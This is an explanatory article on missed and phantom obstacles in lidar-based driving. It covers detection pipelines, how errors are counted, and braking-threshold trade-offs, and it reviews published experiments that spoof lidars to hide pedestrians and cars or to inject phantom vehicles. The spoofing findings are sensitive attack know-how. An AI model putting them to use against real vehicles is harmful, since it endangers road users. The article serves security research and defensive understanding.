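# Missed Obstacles and Phantom Obstacles: False Negatives and False Positives in Lidar-Based Driving under Adversarial Sensor Conditions

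## What counts as a missed obstacle, and what counts as a phantom?

Lidar (light detection and ranging) is a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Most commercially operated self-driving vehicles carry one. Onboard software turns its measurements into a list of nearby cars, pedestrians and other obstacles, and the vehicle uses that list to steer and brake.

A false negative, or miss, is a real obstacle that the perception software does not report. A false positive, or phantom, is a reported obstacle that does not exist. A miss can lead to a collision, and a phantom can make the car stop suddenly on a clear road. Weather, reflective surfaces, and deliberate interference with the sensor can each cause both kinds of error. Comparing the two requires counting them, and the conventions for counting are less obvious than the definitions.

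### From laser pulse to brakes

A lidar sends short pulses of light and times their return. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond and has to go out and back, so each nanosecond of delay corresponds to 15 cm of distance. The sensor that Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) used in *Ghost-FWL*, a study of false reflections, records 700 steps of roughly one nanosecond in every direction it scans, giving it a range of 105 m.

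For each direction, the receiver records a curve of light intensity over time, with a bump wherever the pulse met something. Peak detection then turns the highest bumps into points in space and discards the rest. Typical lidars output only the two or three strongest peaks per direction, according to *Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026), so a faint return from a real car may never become a point. The points from one scan make up the point cloud. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a driving dataset whose lidar turned 20 times a second and returned up to 1.4 million points per second, or about 70,000 per scan. The points thin out quickly with distance. An object in that dataset has up to 12,000 points at 3 m and up to 100 at 80 m.

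Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes the rest of the chain in version 2.0.0 of the open-source driving software. A neural network called the detector takes in the point cloud and outputs boxes, each with a position, a size, a heading, a class such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The default network, CenterPoint, discards boxes that score below 0.35. This threshold is the detector's operating point, and it sets the balance between misses and phantoms. A second branch removes the ground from the cloud and groups the remaining points into clusters, to supplement the network on objects it handles badly.

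Both branches feed a tracker, which links detections across scans, gives each object an identity and estimates its speed. Trackers also filter errors. *AB3DMOT*, the tracking method in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019), keeps out brief phantoms by starting a new track only after a detection has found a match in several consecutive scans. It also bridges brief misses by keeping an unmatched track for some scans before deleting it. By default, Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* similarly withholds tentative objects and gives a track a lifetime of one second.

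The software then predicts where each tracked object will go and plans the vehicle's motion. If an obstacle lies close enough to the planned path, Autoware's obstacle-stop module inserts a stopping point in front of it. The module cancels the stop if it would require unusually hard braking, because a separate component handles emergencies. Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* describes that component, which projects the vehicle's path ahead and signals an emergency stop when the nearest obstacle on it is closer than the distance needed to react and brake, plus a margin. The emergency component can take its obstacles from the tracked objects or directly from the point cloud. Using the point cloud directly gives some protection when the detector has missed something, but it also means that stray points can stop the vehicle even if the detector never produced a box. The component's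 height limits are meant to prevent what the documentation calls "ghost brake by false positive point clouds".

An error at one stage can therefore disappear by the next. A car that drops out of the detector's output for a single scan, a twentieth of a second on the nuScenes lidar, will usually still be on the planner's list. Most published counts of misses and phantoms describe the detector's output scan by scan, so on their own they are weak evidence of what the vehicle would have done.

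### Matching reports to objects

To count a detector's errors, evaluators compare its output with boxes that human annotators have drawn around every object in a recorded scan. A program matches the detector's boxes with the annotators' boxes, one to one. An unmatched detector box is a false positive, and an unmatched annotator box is a false negative. The counts depend on how close two boxes must be to match, and the large datasets use different rules for this.

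nuScenes matches a detected box to a labelled one only if their centres lie within a set distance of each other on the ground, commonly 2 m. If a detector places a real car 2.1 m from its true position, the detection counts as a phantom and the car counts as missed, because neither has a match. With a 4 m limit, which nuScenes also uses, the same detection would produce neither error.

The KITTI and Waymo datasets use overlap instead. Intersection over union (IoU) is the volume that two boxes share, divided by the volume that they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical ones, and both datasets require at least 0.7 for vehicles. Even small position errors can bring a box below this threshold. If a reported box has exactly the right size and heading but is shifted by a distance x along a car of length L, the IoU is (L − x)/(L + x). For a car 4.5 m long,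 an error of 0.8 m brings it just under 0.7. If the car is 1.8 m wide, a sideways error of a third of a metre is also enough. The car reported 2.1 m too far ahead has an IoU of 0.36.

Caesar and colleagues chose centre distance because overlap is unreliable for small objects. A pedestrian's box has such a small footprint that a modest shift leaves no overlap. But under their 2 m rule, a box 1.9 m to the side of that same car counts as a correct detection even though it does not touch the car. A box turned at right angles to the car would also count, because matching does not depend on heading.

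*Contour Errors* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules on 58,285 pairs of real and reported cars from nuScenes, matched by a third rule of its own. About 43% of the pairs passed the overlap test and about 90% passed the 2 m test. For pedestrians, the figures were 8% and 93%. The gap was much smaller in a second count, limited to boxes scoring at least 0.635 and cars within 30 m. Among cars 20 to 30 m away, 6,783 counted as found under the overlap rule and 7,069 under the distance rule. The choice of rule seems to matter most for distant or low-scoring boxes, but any count of misses or phantoms is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

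"False positive" in a results table also covers more than "phantom" does in ordinary use. In Patel and Jung's study of car detectors, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a wrong detection can be a box where no object stands, a box on a real car that fails the overlap test, a second box on a car that already has one, or a box on something that is not a car or that the annotators never marked. Only the first is an obstacle that does not exist. *LET-3D-AP* (2022), which proposes a more tolerant score, notes that a box with little or no overlap may still be useful to the driving system. A planner that receives the car 2.1 m too far ahead can still slow down for it, though it may leave too little room. The same error sideways can put the car in the wrong lane or remove it from the vehicle's own lane.

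The reference list can also omit real objects. The nuScenes annotators marked an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it, so an object that returned nothing to either sensor cannot count as a miss. An experiment that deliberately removes points must therefore take its reference boxes from undisturbed data. Otherwise, a car that lost all its points would be left out of the reference list and not counted as missed.

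### Precision, recall and mean average precision

Imagine a scan with ten real objects. The detector reports ten boxes, of which eight match real objects and two match nothing. There are then eight true positives (TP), two false positives (FP) and two false negatives (FN), and two ratios summarise them:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 8 / 10 = 0.8

Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 8 / 10 = 0.8

Phantoms lower precision, which is the share of reports that are real, and misses lower recall, which is the share of real objects that the detector reports. If the car reported 2.1 m off is one of the eight matches, tightening the limit from 4 m to 2 m turns that match into both a miss and a phantom. The count becomes seven found, three missed and three false, and both ratios fall to 0.7 even though the detector has not changed.

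Neither formula includes empty road that the detector correctly leaves empty. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, explains that evaluators often leave these true negatives uncounted because there are an enormous number of places where a detector could put a box and correctly does not. A detector therefore has no natural false-positive rate like that of a medical test, so any rate of phantoms needs another denominator, such as the number of reports or scans.

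Precision and recall also depend on the score threshold. If the evaluator keeps only boxes that score 0.7 or more, the imaginary detector might report five of the ten objects and nothing false, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Lowering the threshold from high to low traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under that curve is the average precision for one class of object. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over classes. In nuScenes, it also averages over four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m), after discarding the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%. The car that is 2.1 m off counts as a match only at the 4 m limit.

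Researchers use mAP to rank detectors because it does not depend on a chosen confidence threshold. A vehicle on the road does use a threshold, and two detectors with the same mAP can make quite different errors at that threshold. Some evaluations therefore report error counts as well. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026), for instance, reports mAP along with the number of hits, false reports and misses at a score threshold of 0.3 and a matching distance of 2 m. Neither mAP nor these counts depend on where an object is relative to the vehicle, so a parked car well behind it counts as much as one stopped directly ahead. Metrics weighted by consequence try to correct this.

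### Natural and deliberate disturbance

Both errors occur without an attack, sometimes in good weather. On a clear day in Seoul, lidar points from roadside bushes formed clusters shaped somewhat like vehicles. *Toward Robust LiDAR based 3D Object Detection via Density-Aware Adaptive Thresholding* (2024) reports that the driving software mistook them for cars changing lanes and that the vehicle stopped suddenly. An emergency-braking monitor in *Improving Functional Reliability of Near-Field Monitoring for Emergency Braking in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) was so sensitive that it often braked unnecessarily.

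Fog can both add false points to the point cloud and remove real ones. Droplets near the sensor scatter light back and create points where there is only air. The light that reaches a car and returns is weaker, so it may fall below the peaks that the sensor keeps, and a detector cannot recover a return that the sensor has discarded. Ikeda, Oishi and their co-authors recorded vehicles 10 to 20 m away through artificial fog. In the hardest recordings, where fog had cut the object's reflection to less than 40% of its clear-air strength, the return from the object was among the three strongest peaks for only 34.9% of the relevant laser directions.

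Road spray similarly hides real objects, and according to *Towards Robust 3D Object Detection In Rainy Conditions* (2023), it can look like an oncoming vehicle and in extreme cases trigger an evasive manoeuvre. In the recordings of *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), a lidar detector falsely detected objects in the spray and missed the vehicle producing it. Glass mostly adds points, because a pulse that bounces off a shopfront can return by an indirect path and register as an object behind the pane. Ikeda, Hara and their co-authors cut the resulting false detections about fiftyfold by filtering such reflections out of the raw signal.

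In adversarial sensor conditions, someone deliberately removes points from the lidar point cloud or adds points to it. This is generally called spoofing, which means feeding a sensor false signals from outside, without access to the vehicle's software. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for lidar perception under attack, divides spoofing into two main types.

A removal attack makes a real object's points disappear from the point cloud while the object stays in place. The attack is meant to make the detector miss the object by leaving few or no points from which to form a bounding box.

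An injection attack adds points that resemble an object to the point cloud, in a place where there is no object. If the detector forms a box around them, that box is a phantom.

By the definitions above, the errors an attacker causes are the same as those fog and spray produce, and a scoring program counts them the same way. Natural errors occur wherever the fog or a car-like bush happens to be, but an attacker can choose which object disappears or where a false one appears, and can time the error to do the most harm. Injected points may also resemble a vehicle much more closely than spray does, in which case a detector that reports a vehicle is working as trained.

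A good record in bad weather is therefore only limited evidence that a system can withstand an attack. An error rate measured in rain averages over situations that nobody selected, most of them harmless, but an attacker has no reason to choose typical situations. Existing robustness benchmarks such as KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C mainly test the effects of weather, sensor noise and lost laser beams. Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark because these tests largely leave out deliberate interference.

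## Why does reducing one error tend to increase the other?

A detector usually scores obstacles higher than empty road, but a bush shaped like a car can score higher than a real pedestrian in fog. Wherever the braking threshold is set, some clear roads will score above it and some real obstacles will score below it. Lowering the threshold catches more obstacles but also makes the vehicle brake more often when the road is clear.

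Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical account of this problem. It grew out of 1950s work on noisy communication channels, and researchers have since applied it to baggage screening and medical tests. Its main consequence, as Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) state in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, is that nobody can reduce misses without accepting more false alarms as long as the overlap between the scores for the two situations stays the same.

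The theory requires a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle should brake for something directly ahead, answered anew with each scan. At each scan, the road ahead either has an obstacle or is clear, so the number of scans taken when it is clear is a natural denominator for the phantom rate.

### When to brake

Suppose a scan produces the score x. Braking is a mistake if the road is clear, and driving on is a mistake if it is not. The expected cost of each choice is the cost of the mistake multiplied by its probability:

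Expected cost of braking = cost of a phantom × P(clear | x)

Expected cost of driving on = cost of a miss × P(obstacle | x)

P(obstacle | x) is the probability of an obstacle given the score. The vehicle should brake when driving on has the higher expected cost. By Bayes' rule, P(obstacle | x) is proportional to P(obstacle), the probability before the scan, times p(x | obstacle), which measures how often obstacles produce that score. The same holds for a clear road. Substituting and rearranging gives the braking rule:

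Brake if p(x | obstacle) / p(x | clear) > (cost of a phantom × P(clear)) / (cost of a miss × P(obstacle))

The left side is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 20, obstacles produce this score 20 times as often as clear roads do. The right side is the threshold, which rises when obstacles are rare, because most high scores then come from the many clear roads, and falls when misses do more harm. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, points out that both conditions apply to baggage screeners and radiologists, since bombs and tumours are rare but missing one can be disastrous.

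Each cost in Landy's derivation is a difference between two outcomes. The cost of a miss is how much worse the outcome is than if the vehicle had braked, so a crash that braking could not have prevented or made less severe adds nothing to it.

In a simpler form, the rule is to brake when the probability of an obstacle exceeds the harm of braking for a phantom divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of missing a real obstacle. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) gives the example of a missed collision that is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. The alarm should then sound at a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 1%, and a vehicle that follows the rule will often brake for things that are probably not there.

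### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up to show the size of the effects. On a clear road, the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With an obstacle ahead, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is still 1. One scan in a thousand has an obstacle, and a miss does as much harm as 100 phantoms.

The threshold on the likelihood ratio is (1 × 0.999) / (100 × 0.001), or about 10. For these two distributions, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 3x − 4.5. Setting that equal to the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, gives a score threshold of about 2.27.

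The two pressures on the threshold simply add up. With equal costs and equally common obstacles and clear roads, it would lie halfway between the means, at 1.5. The rarity of obstacles raises it by 2.30, and the high cost of a miss lowers it by 1.54. At 2.27, the vehicle brakes on 1.2% of clear scans and misses 23% of obstacles. Other thresholds do worse overall:

| Score threshold | Phantoms per million scans | Misses per million scans | Total cost, in phantoms |
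|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 66,700 | 67 | 73,400 |
| 2.27 | 11,700 | 232 | 34,900 |
| 3.00 | 1,350 | 500 | 51,300 |
| 3.80 | 72 | 789 | 79,000 |

The last row would be the best choice if a miss and a phantom were equally harmful. Even at a threshold of 2.27, the vehicle brakes for about 15 phantoms for every real obstacle, because clear scans are so common. On a busier street, where one scan in a hundred contains an obstacle, the best threshold falls to 1.5.

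If interference weakens the evidence from obstacles so that their mean score drops from 3 to 1, and the threshold stays at 2.27, misses rise from 23% to about 90%. Lowering the threshold to 0.27 brings misses back to 23%, but the vehicle then brakes on about 39% of clear scans, including those taken when nobody is interfering.

Applying the cost rule would not lead to this choice. If every obstacle looked that faint, the rule would give a threshold of 2.80 and the system would miss 96% of them, because the evidence would be too weak to justify so many false stops. This odd result for a safety system depends on treating the attack as permanent. An attacker interferes at chosen moments, so a threshold that minimises average cost can be badly wrong during an attack.

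Interference can also make a clear road resemble one with an obstacle. If it raises the clear-road mean to 3, the vehicle brakes on about 77% of clear-road scans, as often as it would for a real obstacle. Raising the threshold to 5.27 would bring the phantom rate under attack back to 1.2%, but the vehicle would then miss about 99% of real obstacles.

### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how one detector performs at every threshold. The horizontal axis gives the share of clear scans on which the vehicle brakes, and the vertical axis gives the share of obstacles for which it brakes. Raising the threshold moves the operating point down and to the left, towards fewer phantoms and more misses. A perfect detector would reach the top left corner.

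The slope of the curve shows how much the miss rate falls for a small increase in the phantom rate. According to *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), the slope at the best operating point equals the threshold on the likelihood ratio. That threshold is about 10 in the invented example, so a small increase in the phantom rate there cuts the miss rate by about ten times as much. Obstacles are about a thousand times rarer than clear scans and a miss is 100 times as harmful as a phantom, so the harm from the added phantoms about equals the harm prevented by fewer misses.

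The area under the curve measures how well a detector separates obstacles from clear scenes. Landy shows that it equals the probability that a randomly chosen obstacle scores higher than a randomly chosen clear scene. The area is 0.98 for the invented detector and falls to 0.76 when interference lowers the mean obstacle score to 1. If obstacles and clear scenes have the same distribution of scores, the area is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

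Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, measured a curve of this kind on an instrumented golf cart, and the area under it was 0.898. Radar located possible obstacles, and a camera check confirmed those whose patch of the image contained enough edges. The test set had 317 hand-labelled patches, 159 with an obstacle and 158 without. At the threshold in use, the check missed 1 obstacle and wrongly confirmed 80 patches that had none. Roughly tripling the threshold cut the false confirmations to 24 and raised the misses to 29. At six times the original threshold, the check missed more than half of the obstacles.

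The team kept the low threshold. In staged tests, the cart braked for all 33 hazards, but it also braked in all three tests where the objects were outside its path.

Akula and colleagues also report that precision fell from about 0.77 by day to 0.27 in the evening, which they attribute to street lights and reflections adding edges to the image. But the scarcity of obstacles in the evening patches is enough to account for the drop. According to counts reconstructed from the published ratios, the check wrongly confirmed 38 of 78 obstacle-free patches in the evening (49%) and 42 of 80 by day (53%). Only 14 of the 92 evening patches contained an obstacle, compared with 145 of the 225 daytime ones, so false confirmations outnumbered correct ones in the evening even though the error rate was similar. The team chose the patches partly by how many edges they contained, so these rates may not hold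 on the road.

Vehicle makers choose different points on the curve. *Phantom Braking in Automated Vehicles* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) compares two hypothetical vehicles with equally good sensors. One brakes at 75% of empty pedestrian crossings and fails to brake for 1% of pedestrians. The other brakes at 1% of empty crossings and fails to brake for 75% of pedestrians. Berge and colleagues think makers of automated vehicles probably prefer the cautious end of this range. They mention a shuttle service that had to have tall roadside grass cut because the grass kept triggering emergency stops.

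*Vision Zero* (2019) describes the opposite choice in ordinary cars, whose makers tune automatic emergency braking for extremely few phantoms and accept more misses. The cost rule can account for both choices. A human driver may well brake for an obstacle the system has missed, so a miss does less harm than it would in a driverless vehicle. *Vision Zero* also argues that a gentler form of automatic braking could use a lower threshold, because a false activation would not jolt the driver or surprise the driver behind.

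### Waiting for another scan

At ten scans a second, a phantom rate of 1% per scan produces one phantom every ten seconds on average. The usual remedy is to brake only after several detections in a row. If errors in different scans are independent, the chance of three phantoms in a row is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, and the vehicle would brake for nothing about once in 28 hours of driving. That is still frequent by railway standards. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) cites a suggested limit of one false emergency braking in 10,000 hours.

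Waiting for the second and third detections adds a delay of at least 0.2 s, during which a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h covers 3.3 m. The delay is longer if the detector sometimes misses the obstacle, because each miss restarts the count. In the invented example, where the detector finds an obstacle in 77% of scans, getting three detections in a row takes 5.2 scans on average, compared with 1.3 for a single detection. The difference is about 0.4 s, or 6.5 m at 60 km/h.

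Extra scans add information, so they can reduce both errors. If the vehicle in the example averaged three independent scores and used the best threshold for the average, its phantom rate would fall to 0.12% and its miss rate to 1.6%, but it would decide at least 0.2 s later.

The assumption that errors in successive scans are independent is doubtful even without an attacker, since a bush that looks like a car in one scan will probably look like one in the next. It fails completely under a sustained attack. If interference keeps making a clear road score like an obstacle, the chance that three given consecutive scans all produce a phantom rises from one in a million to about 45%. Requiring confirmation across three scans makes a sustained removal attack worse, because an obstacle detected in only 10% of scans has about a one in a thousand chance of being detected in three given scans in a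 row.

The tracker in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* shows what such rules do on real recordings. A 2023 literature review, *3D Multiple Object Tracking on Autonomous Driving*, calls it one of the most important baselines for lidar tracking, and *EagerMOT* (2021), a later tracker, follows its approach to managing tracks. By default, it confirms an object after three matched scans and drops it after two without a match. KITTI's lidar scans ten times a second, so these periods amount to a few tenths of a second. The tracker's developers varied both settings on KITTI recordings of cars:

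| Matched scans to confirm | Unmatched scans before dropping | Phantoms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 797 | 693 |
| 3 | 2 | 365 | 788 |
| 5 | 2 | 278 | 988 |
| 3 | 1 | 380 | 964 |
| 3 | 3 | 503 | 775 |

Going from one scan to three removed 432 phantoms but added 95 misses. Going from three to five removed only 87 more phantoms and added 200 misses. Keeping unmatched objects for a third scan prevented 13 misses but added 138 phantoms. Dropping them after a single scan produced more of both errors than the default, so the trade-off applies only after obviously poor settings are excluded.

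The developers judged three scans best because their accuracy score subtracts misses and phantoms equally. If a miss were weighted more than about 4.5 times as heavily as a phantom, confirming at once would score better on the same counts. The counts don't show whether a car was in the vehicle's path, so many of these errors might never have affected the brakes.

An object that disappears for too long must be confirmed again. In the highway runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the controller treated a car ahead as new if it had vanished from perception for more than 0.4 s. Braking then began 0.6 s later than normal on average.

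Delay matters most when an obstacle appears suddenly. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, designed a backup braking system that checks a lidar ten times a second and usually waits for two or three consecutive scans. They tested its decision rule in two sets of 200,000 simulated encounters at up to 30 km/h. When a car ahead braked, the system already had a stable track of it and missed only 0.05% of the avoidable collisions. When a pedestrian-sized object crossed the vehicle's path, the system missed 24.2% of the avoidable collisions. It also braked in 1.12% of the crossings that would have ended without a collision.

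Pan and colleagues accept this trade-off because the main driving system should handle most crossings first. Their design can also shorten the wait when the evidence is strong, braking after a single scan if a newly seen object is already very close and blocks enough of the path.

Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, argue that the right balance between accuracy and speed depends on where the vehicle is. On an empty country road, it may be safer to take longer to establish whether a distant shape is a pedestrian, but in a busy city an extra half-second could be catastrophic. The cost rule also implies that the vehicle should need less evidence to brake in the city, because obstacles are more common there.

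### Improving both errors at once

Better sensors and models improve the whole tradeoff curve because they move the scores of obstacles further from those of clear roads. In the invented example, raising the obstacle mean from 3 to 4 would reduce phantoms from 1.2% to 0.5% and misses from 23% to 7.7%, using the best threshold for each mean.

The tracker's developers saw a similar shift, but for the worse, when they replaced their lidar detector with one that used a single camera image. Phantoms rose from 365 to 1,045 and misses from 788 to 1,894. A worse curve can also mean more false alarms at the same level of safety. In the railway comparison, the weaker of two obstacle-detection systems had to make ten times as many needless stops to be as safe as the stronger one.

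Interference with the sensor worsens the trade-off between missed and phantom obstacles, so adjusting the detection threshold cannot undo it. Recovering the lost performance requires evidence that the attacker has not corrupted, which may come from better processing of the lidar signal or from another sensor.

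## What have experiments shown about hiding real obstacles and creating false ones?

Researchers have been deceiving lidars since 2015, at first by producing a few false points in a laboratory. By 2025, a team had hidden a pedestrian from a car travelling at 60 km/h on a test road. Experiments have also produced phantom cars and walls, but those results carry over less well to newer lidars, most of which make it hard to place false points in a convincing shape. Attacks can still make several of these newer lidars miss real objects.

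### Why a lidar can accept false light

A lidar infers distance from how long its light takes to return, but a basic one cannot check where the light it detects came from. If light from another source arrives while the sensor is waiting for an echo, the sensor can record a false point. The light's arrival time determines how far away that point appears.

False light can also displace a real return, because typical lidars keep only the few strongest peaks in each direction.

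*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes false points as "statistically indistinguishable from legitimate returns" when only the point cloud is available. Software may still be able to detect some attacks from the scene as a whole. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) note in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* that some removal attacks leave a random scatter of points that rarely occurs naturally.

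Many newer lidars have features that make them harder to fool with false light. Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker cannot predict when the next one will be sent. Pulse fingerprinting gives the sensor's own pulses a recognisable pattern, and the sensor rejects returns that lack it. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, not to withstand deliberate attacks.

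### Early phantoms

The first demonstration, in 2015, added at least 200 false points to a point cloud, but the researchers had little control over where they appeared. In work published in 2017, researchers could control the points' positions but added only about ten. Later teams raised the number of controlled points to 60 in 2019 and 200 in 2020, and showed that either number could be enough to make a detector report a vehicle that wasn't there.

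These are small numbers for a car, since a real one close in front of the sensor returns about 2,000 points, according to Sato, Hayakawa and their co-authors. But detectors also have to recognise cars that are far away or partly hidden, and those return far fewer. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues explain in *You Can't See Me* (2023), in their review of earlier attacks, that the 2020 work exploited this by imitating those sparse patterns. A detector that ignored such patterns would resist these phantoms, but it would also miss some real cars.

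In early experiments, researchers chose a pattern of points in advance, added it to recorded scans in software, and checked whether a detector reported an obstacle. These results apply to a real vehicle only if an attacker can make a real sensor produce that pattern, and at the time nobody had properly tested that assumption. Almost all the physical evidence came from a single model of lidar, released in 2016.

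### Removing a real object's points

In 2023, Cao and co-authors turned to hiding real obstacles. Earlier attempts had mostly added lidar points around an object to confuse the detector. The 2023 attack removed the object's own points before they reached any detector, so it did not depend on a weakness in a particular neural network.

In one outdoor test, a pedestrian crossed in front of a stationary car with a lidar on its roof. While the pedestrian was in the attacked part of the lidar's view, the number of points on them fell to zero, so Autoware's clustering software had none to group.

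The team then tested the attack on moving sensors. As a car drove towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h, the attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points with a success rate of 92.7%, at least 95% with a success rate of 89.1%, and all of them with a success rate of 83.6%. With the lidar on a small robot moving at 0.1 m/s towards a pedestrian, the corresponding rates were 95.9%, 92.4% and 85.4%. The failures came mainly from imprecise aim.

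This study is often cited for its 92.7% figure, which is easy to misread. The figure measures how often most of an object's points disappeared, and a detector might still find the object from the remaining tenth. In later road tests with a different sensor, the detector missed a pedestrian in roughly 80% of cases when an attack removed about 90% of the pedestrian's points. It failed almost every time only when at least 95% of the points were gone.

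The study also used one older sensor model at walking pace. Removing points from it required a predictable scan, which newer sensors with randomised timing do not have. The study therefore did not show whether anyone could hide an object from a newer lidar, or from a car moving at normal speed.

### Nine lidars compared

Sato, Hayakawa and their co-authors tried to create and remove points on nine lidars released between 2016 and 2021, three from an older generation and six from a newer one. They published injection and removal measurements for seven of them.

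On the 2016 sensor, they achieved stronger results than any earlier work, placing more than 6,000 false points and arranging them into recognisable shapes, including a car and a person. Within one scan, the points landed about 10 cm from their intended positions, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 cm from one scan to the next. With this much control, an attacker could give a false car as many points as a real one, and so would not need to rely on detectors accepting objects with few points.

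Of the nine lidars in the study, only the oldest allowed that control, which years of work on phantoms had assumed. Another older model fires two pulses at once, so its false points always appeared in pairs at the same distance. On the newer sensors, randomised timing or fingerprinting prevented the team from choosing a shape.

Counting false points alone would not have shown this difference. One newer sensor accepted more than 19,000 false points, about three times as many as the 2016 model, but they were scattered at random distances. The timing variation the team measured implies that the scatter on the five sensors with randomised timing has a standard deviation of between 1.5 m and 110 m. Even 1.5 m would badly blur the outline of a car, which is about 4.5 m long.

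To test how such points affect detectors, the team simulated a phantom car at distances of up to 14 m in a KITTI scene. They counted a success whenever the detector reported a box that overlapped the phantom's position at all, a far looser test than KITTI's usual 0.7 IoU. Five detector designs trained on KITTI detected the phantom in 80 to 100% of cases when its points were correctly placed. When randomised timing scattered the points, the average for each design fell to between 16% and 34%.

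The protection from randomised timing depends heavily on the detector. When the team trained one design on different datasets, the attack's average success rate under randomised timing ranged from 10% to 100%. The version trained on nuScenes still reported a vehicle every time, however widely the points were scattered. A newer lidar therefore cannot guarantee protection from phantoms if its detector reports objects on very weak evidence.

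### Why removal is harder to prevent

An attacker needs many false points at roughly the right distances to create a phantom car, but can hide a real car just by making its points disappear, and it hardly matters where the false points land. Randomising the lidar's timing scatters the false points but does not restore the real ones.

The measurements on the newer lidars mostly fit this explanation. The removal method that Cao and their co-authors used did not work on any of them, because it needed a predictable scan. A different method that tolerates random timing removed about 80% of the points in the affected region on one sensor and 91% on another. On a third, which has an unusually tall field of view, it removed only about 25% overall, but the losses near the centre, where road users appear, were similar to those on the other sensors. Outdoors, the same method hid five real vehicles from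 the detector in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in all 100 scans over ten seconds.

Two newer sensors kept nearly all their points. For one of them, this is little evidence that it is secure, because the team's apparatus was not suited to that model. The other used pulse fingerprinting and lost only 2.1% of its points, about 113.

In simulation, fingerprinting reversed the usual pattern, cutting the success of removal by 63% on average but the success of phantoms by only 3%. Removal suffered more because a car that loses about a hundred points usually still has enough left to be detected, while a hundred points in the right places were often enough to make a detector report a car that wasn't there. The simulation assumed that an attacker could get a random hundred points of a chosen shape past the fingerprint check, which the team inferred from their measurements but did not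 demonstrate with a real phantom.

So among newer sensors, it is mainly those with randomised timing that resist phantom obstacles better than they resist the removal of real ones. In 2023, fingerprinting seemed like it might protect well against removal too.

### Road tests at up to 60 km/h

An overlapping team, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, returned to both open questions, speed and fingerprinting, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025. They first tested a new removal attack on stationary sensors with pulse fingerprinting. On two models, it removed 96% and 100% of the points in a region large enough to contain most road users. The older method had removed at most about 20% on these sensors, one of which was the same model that had lost only 2.1% of its points in the nine-lidar study. In an outdoor test with that model, the new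 attack made a car 12 m away disappear from Apollo's detector with a success rate of 98% over 15 seconds.

The two studies used different attacks on the same sensor. A low success rate shows that a lidar resists the attack methods tested, and this case suggests that such results can go out of date quickly.

For the driving tests, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road towards a pedestrian, who stood 2 m to the side of the lane for safety. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and recorded how often the detector failed to report the pedestrian. They did this with one newer sensor that relies on randomised timing and another that has fingerprinting. The ranges below cover all six speeds:

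| Distance to pedestrian | Hidden, sensor with randomised timing | Hidden, sensor with fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| 50–70 m | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 81–100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 73–87% |
| 20–30 m | 96–100% | 40–50% |
| 10–20 m | 76–97% | 61–72% |
| 0–10 m | 59–93% | 27–44% |

On the sensor with randomised timing, the detector missed the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was 20 m away. Higher speeds did not make the attack less reliable. This removes most of the doubt about whether the attack would work at ordinary traffic speeds, at least on a straight, flat road. That doubt was reasonable before these tests, because nobody had shown such an attack on a vehicle moving faster than about 5 km/h.

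Sato and colleagues use 20 m as the braking distance at 60 km/h. This excludes reaction time, so a vehicle travelling at that speed that first detects a pedestrian 20 m ahead does not have enough room to stop.

Lowering the detector's score threshold would probably not have helped much. The team had already set it at 0.25, low enough to find the pedestrian in about 90% of undisturbed scans. At 20 to 30 m, the attack removed 97% to 100% of the pedestrian's points, which left the detector almost nothing to score.

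The results for the sensor with fingerprinting are much weaker at close range. At 20 to 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian in 40 to 50% of cases, about as often as it did without any attack. The road test therefore gives no clear evidence that the attack worked on this sensor at the distance where braking becomes urgent. The team attribute the drop mainly to their apparatus, which failed during some scans, and expect better equipment to fix it. The laboratory results make that plausible, but nobody has shown it on the road.

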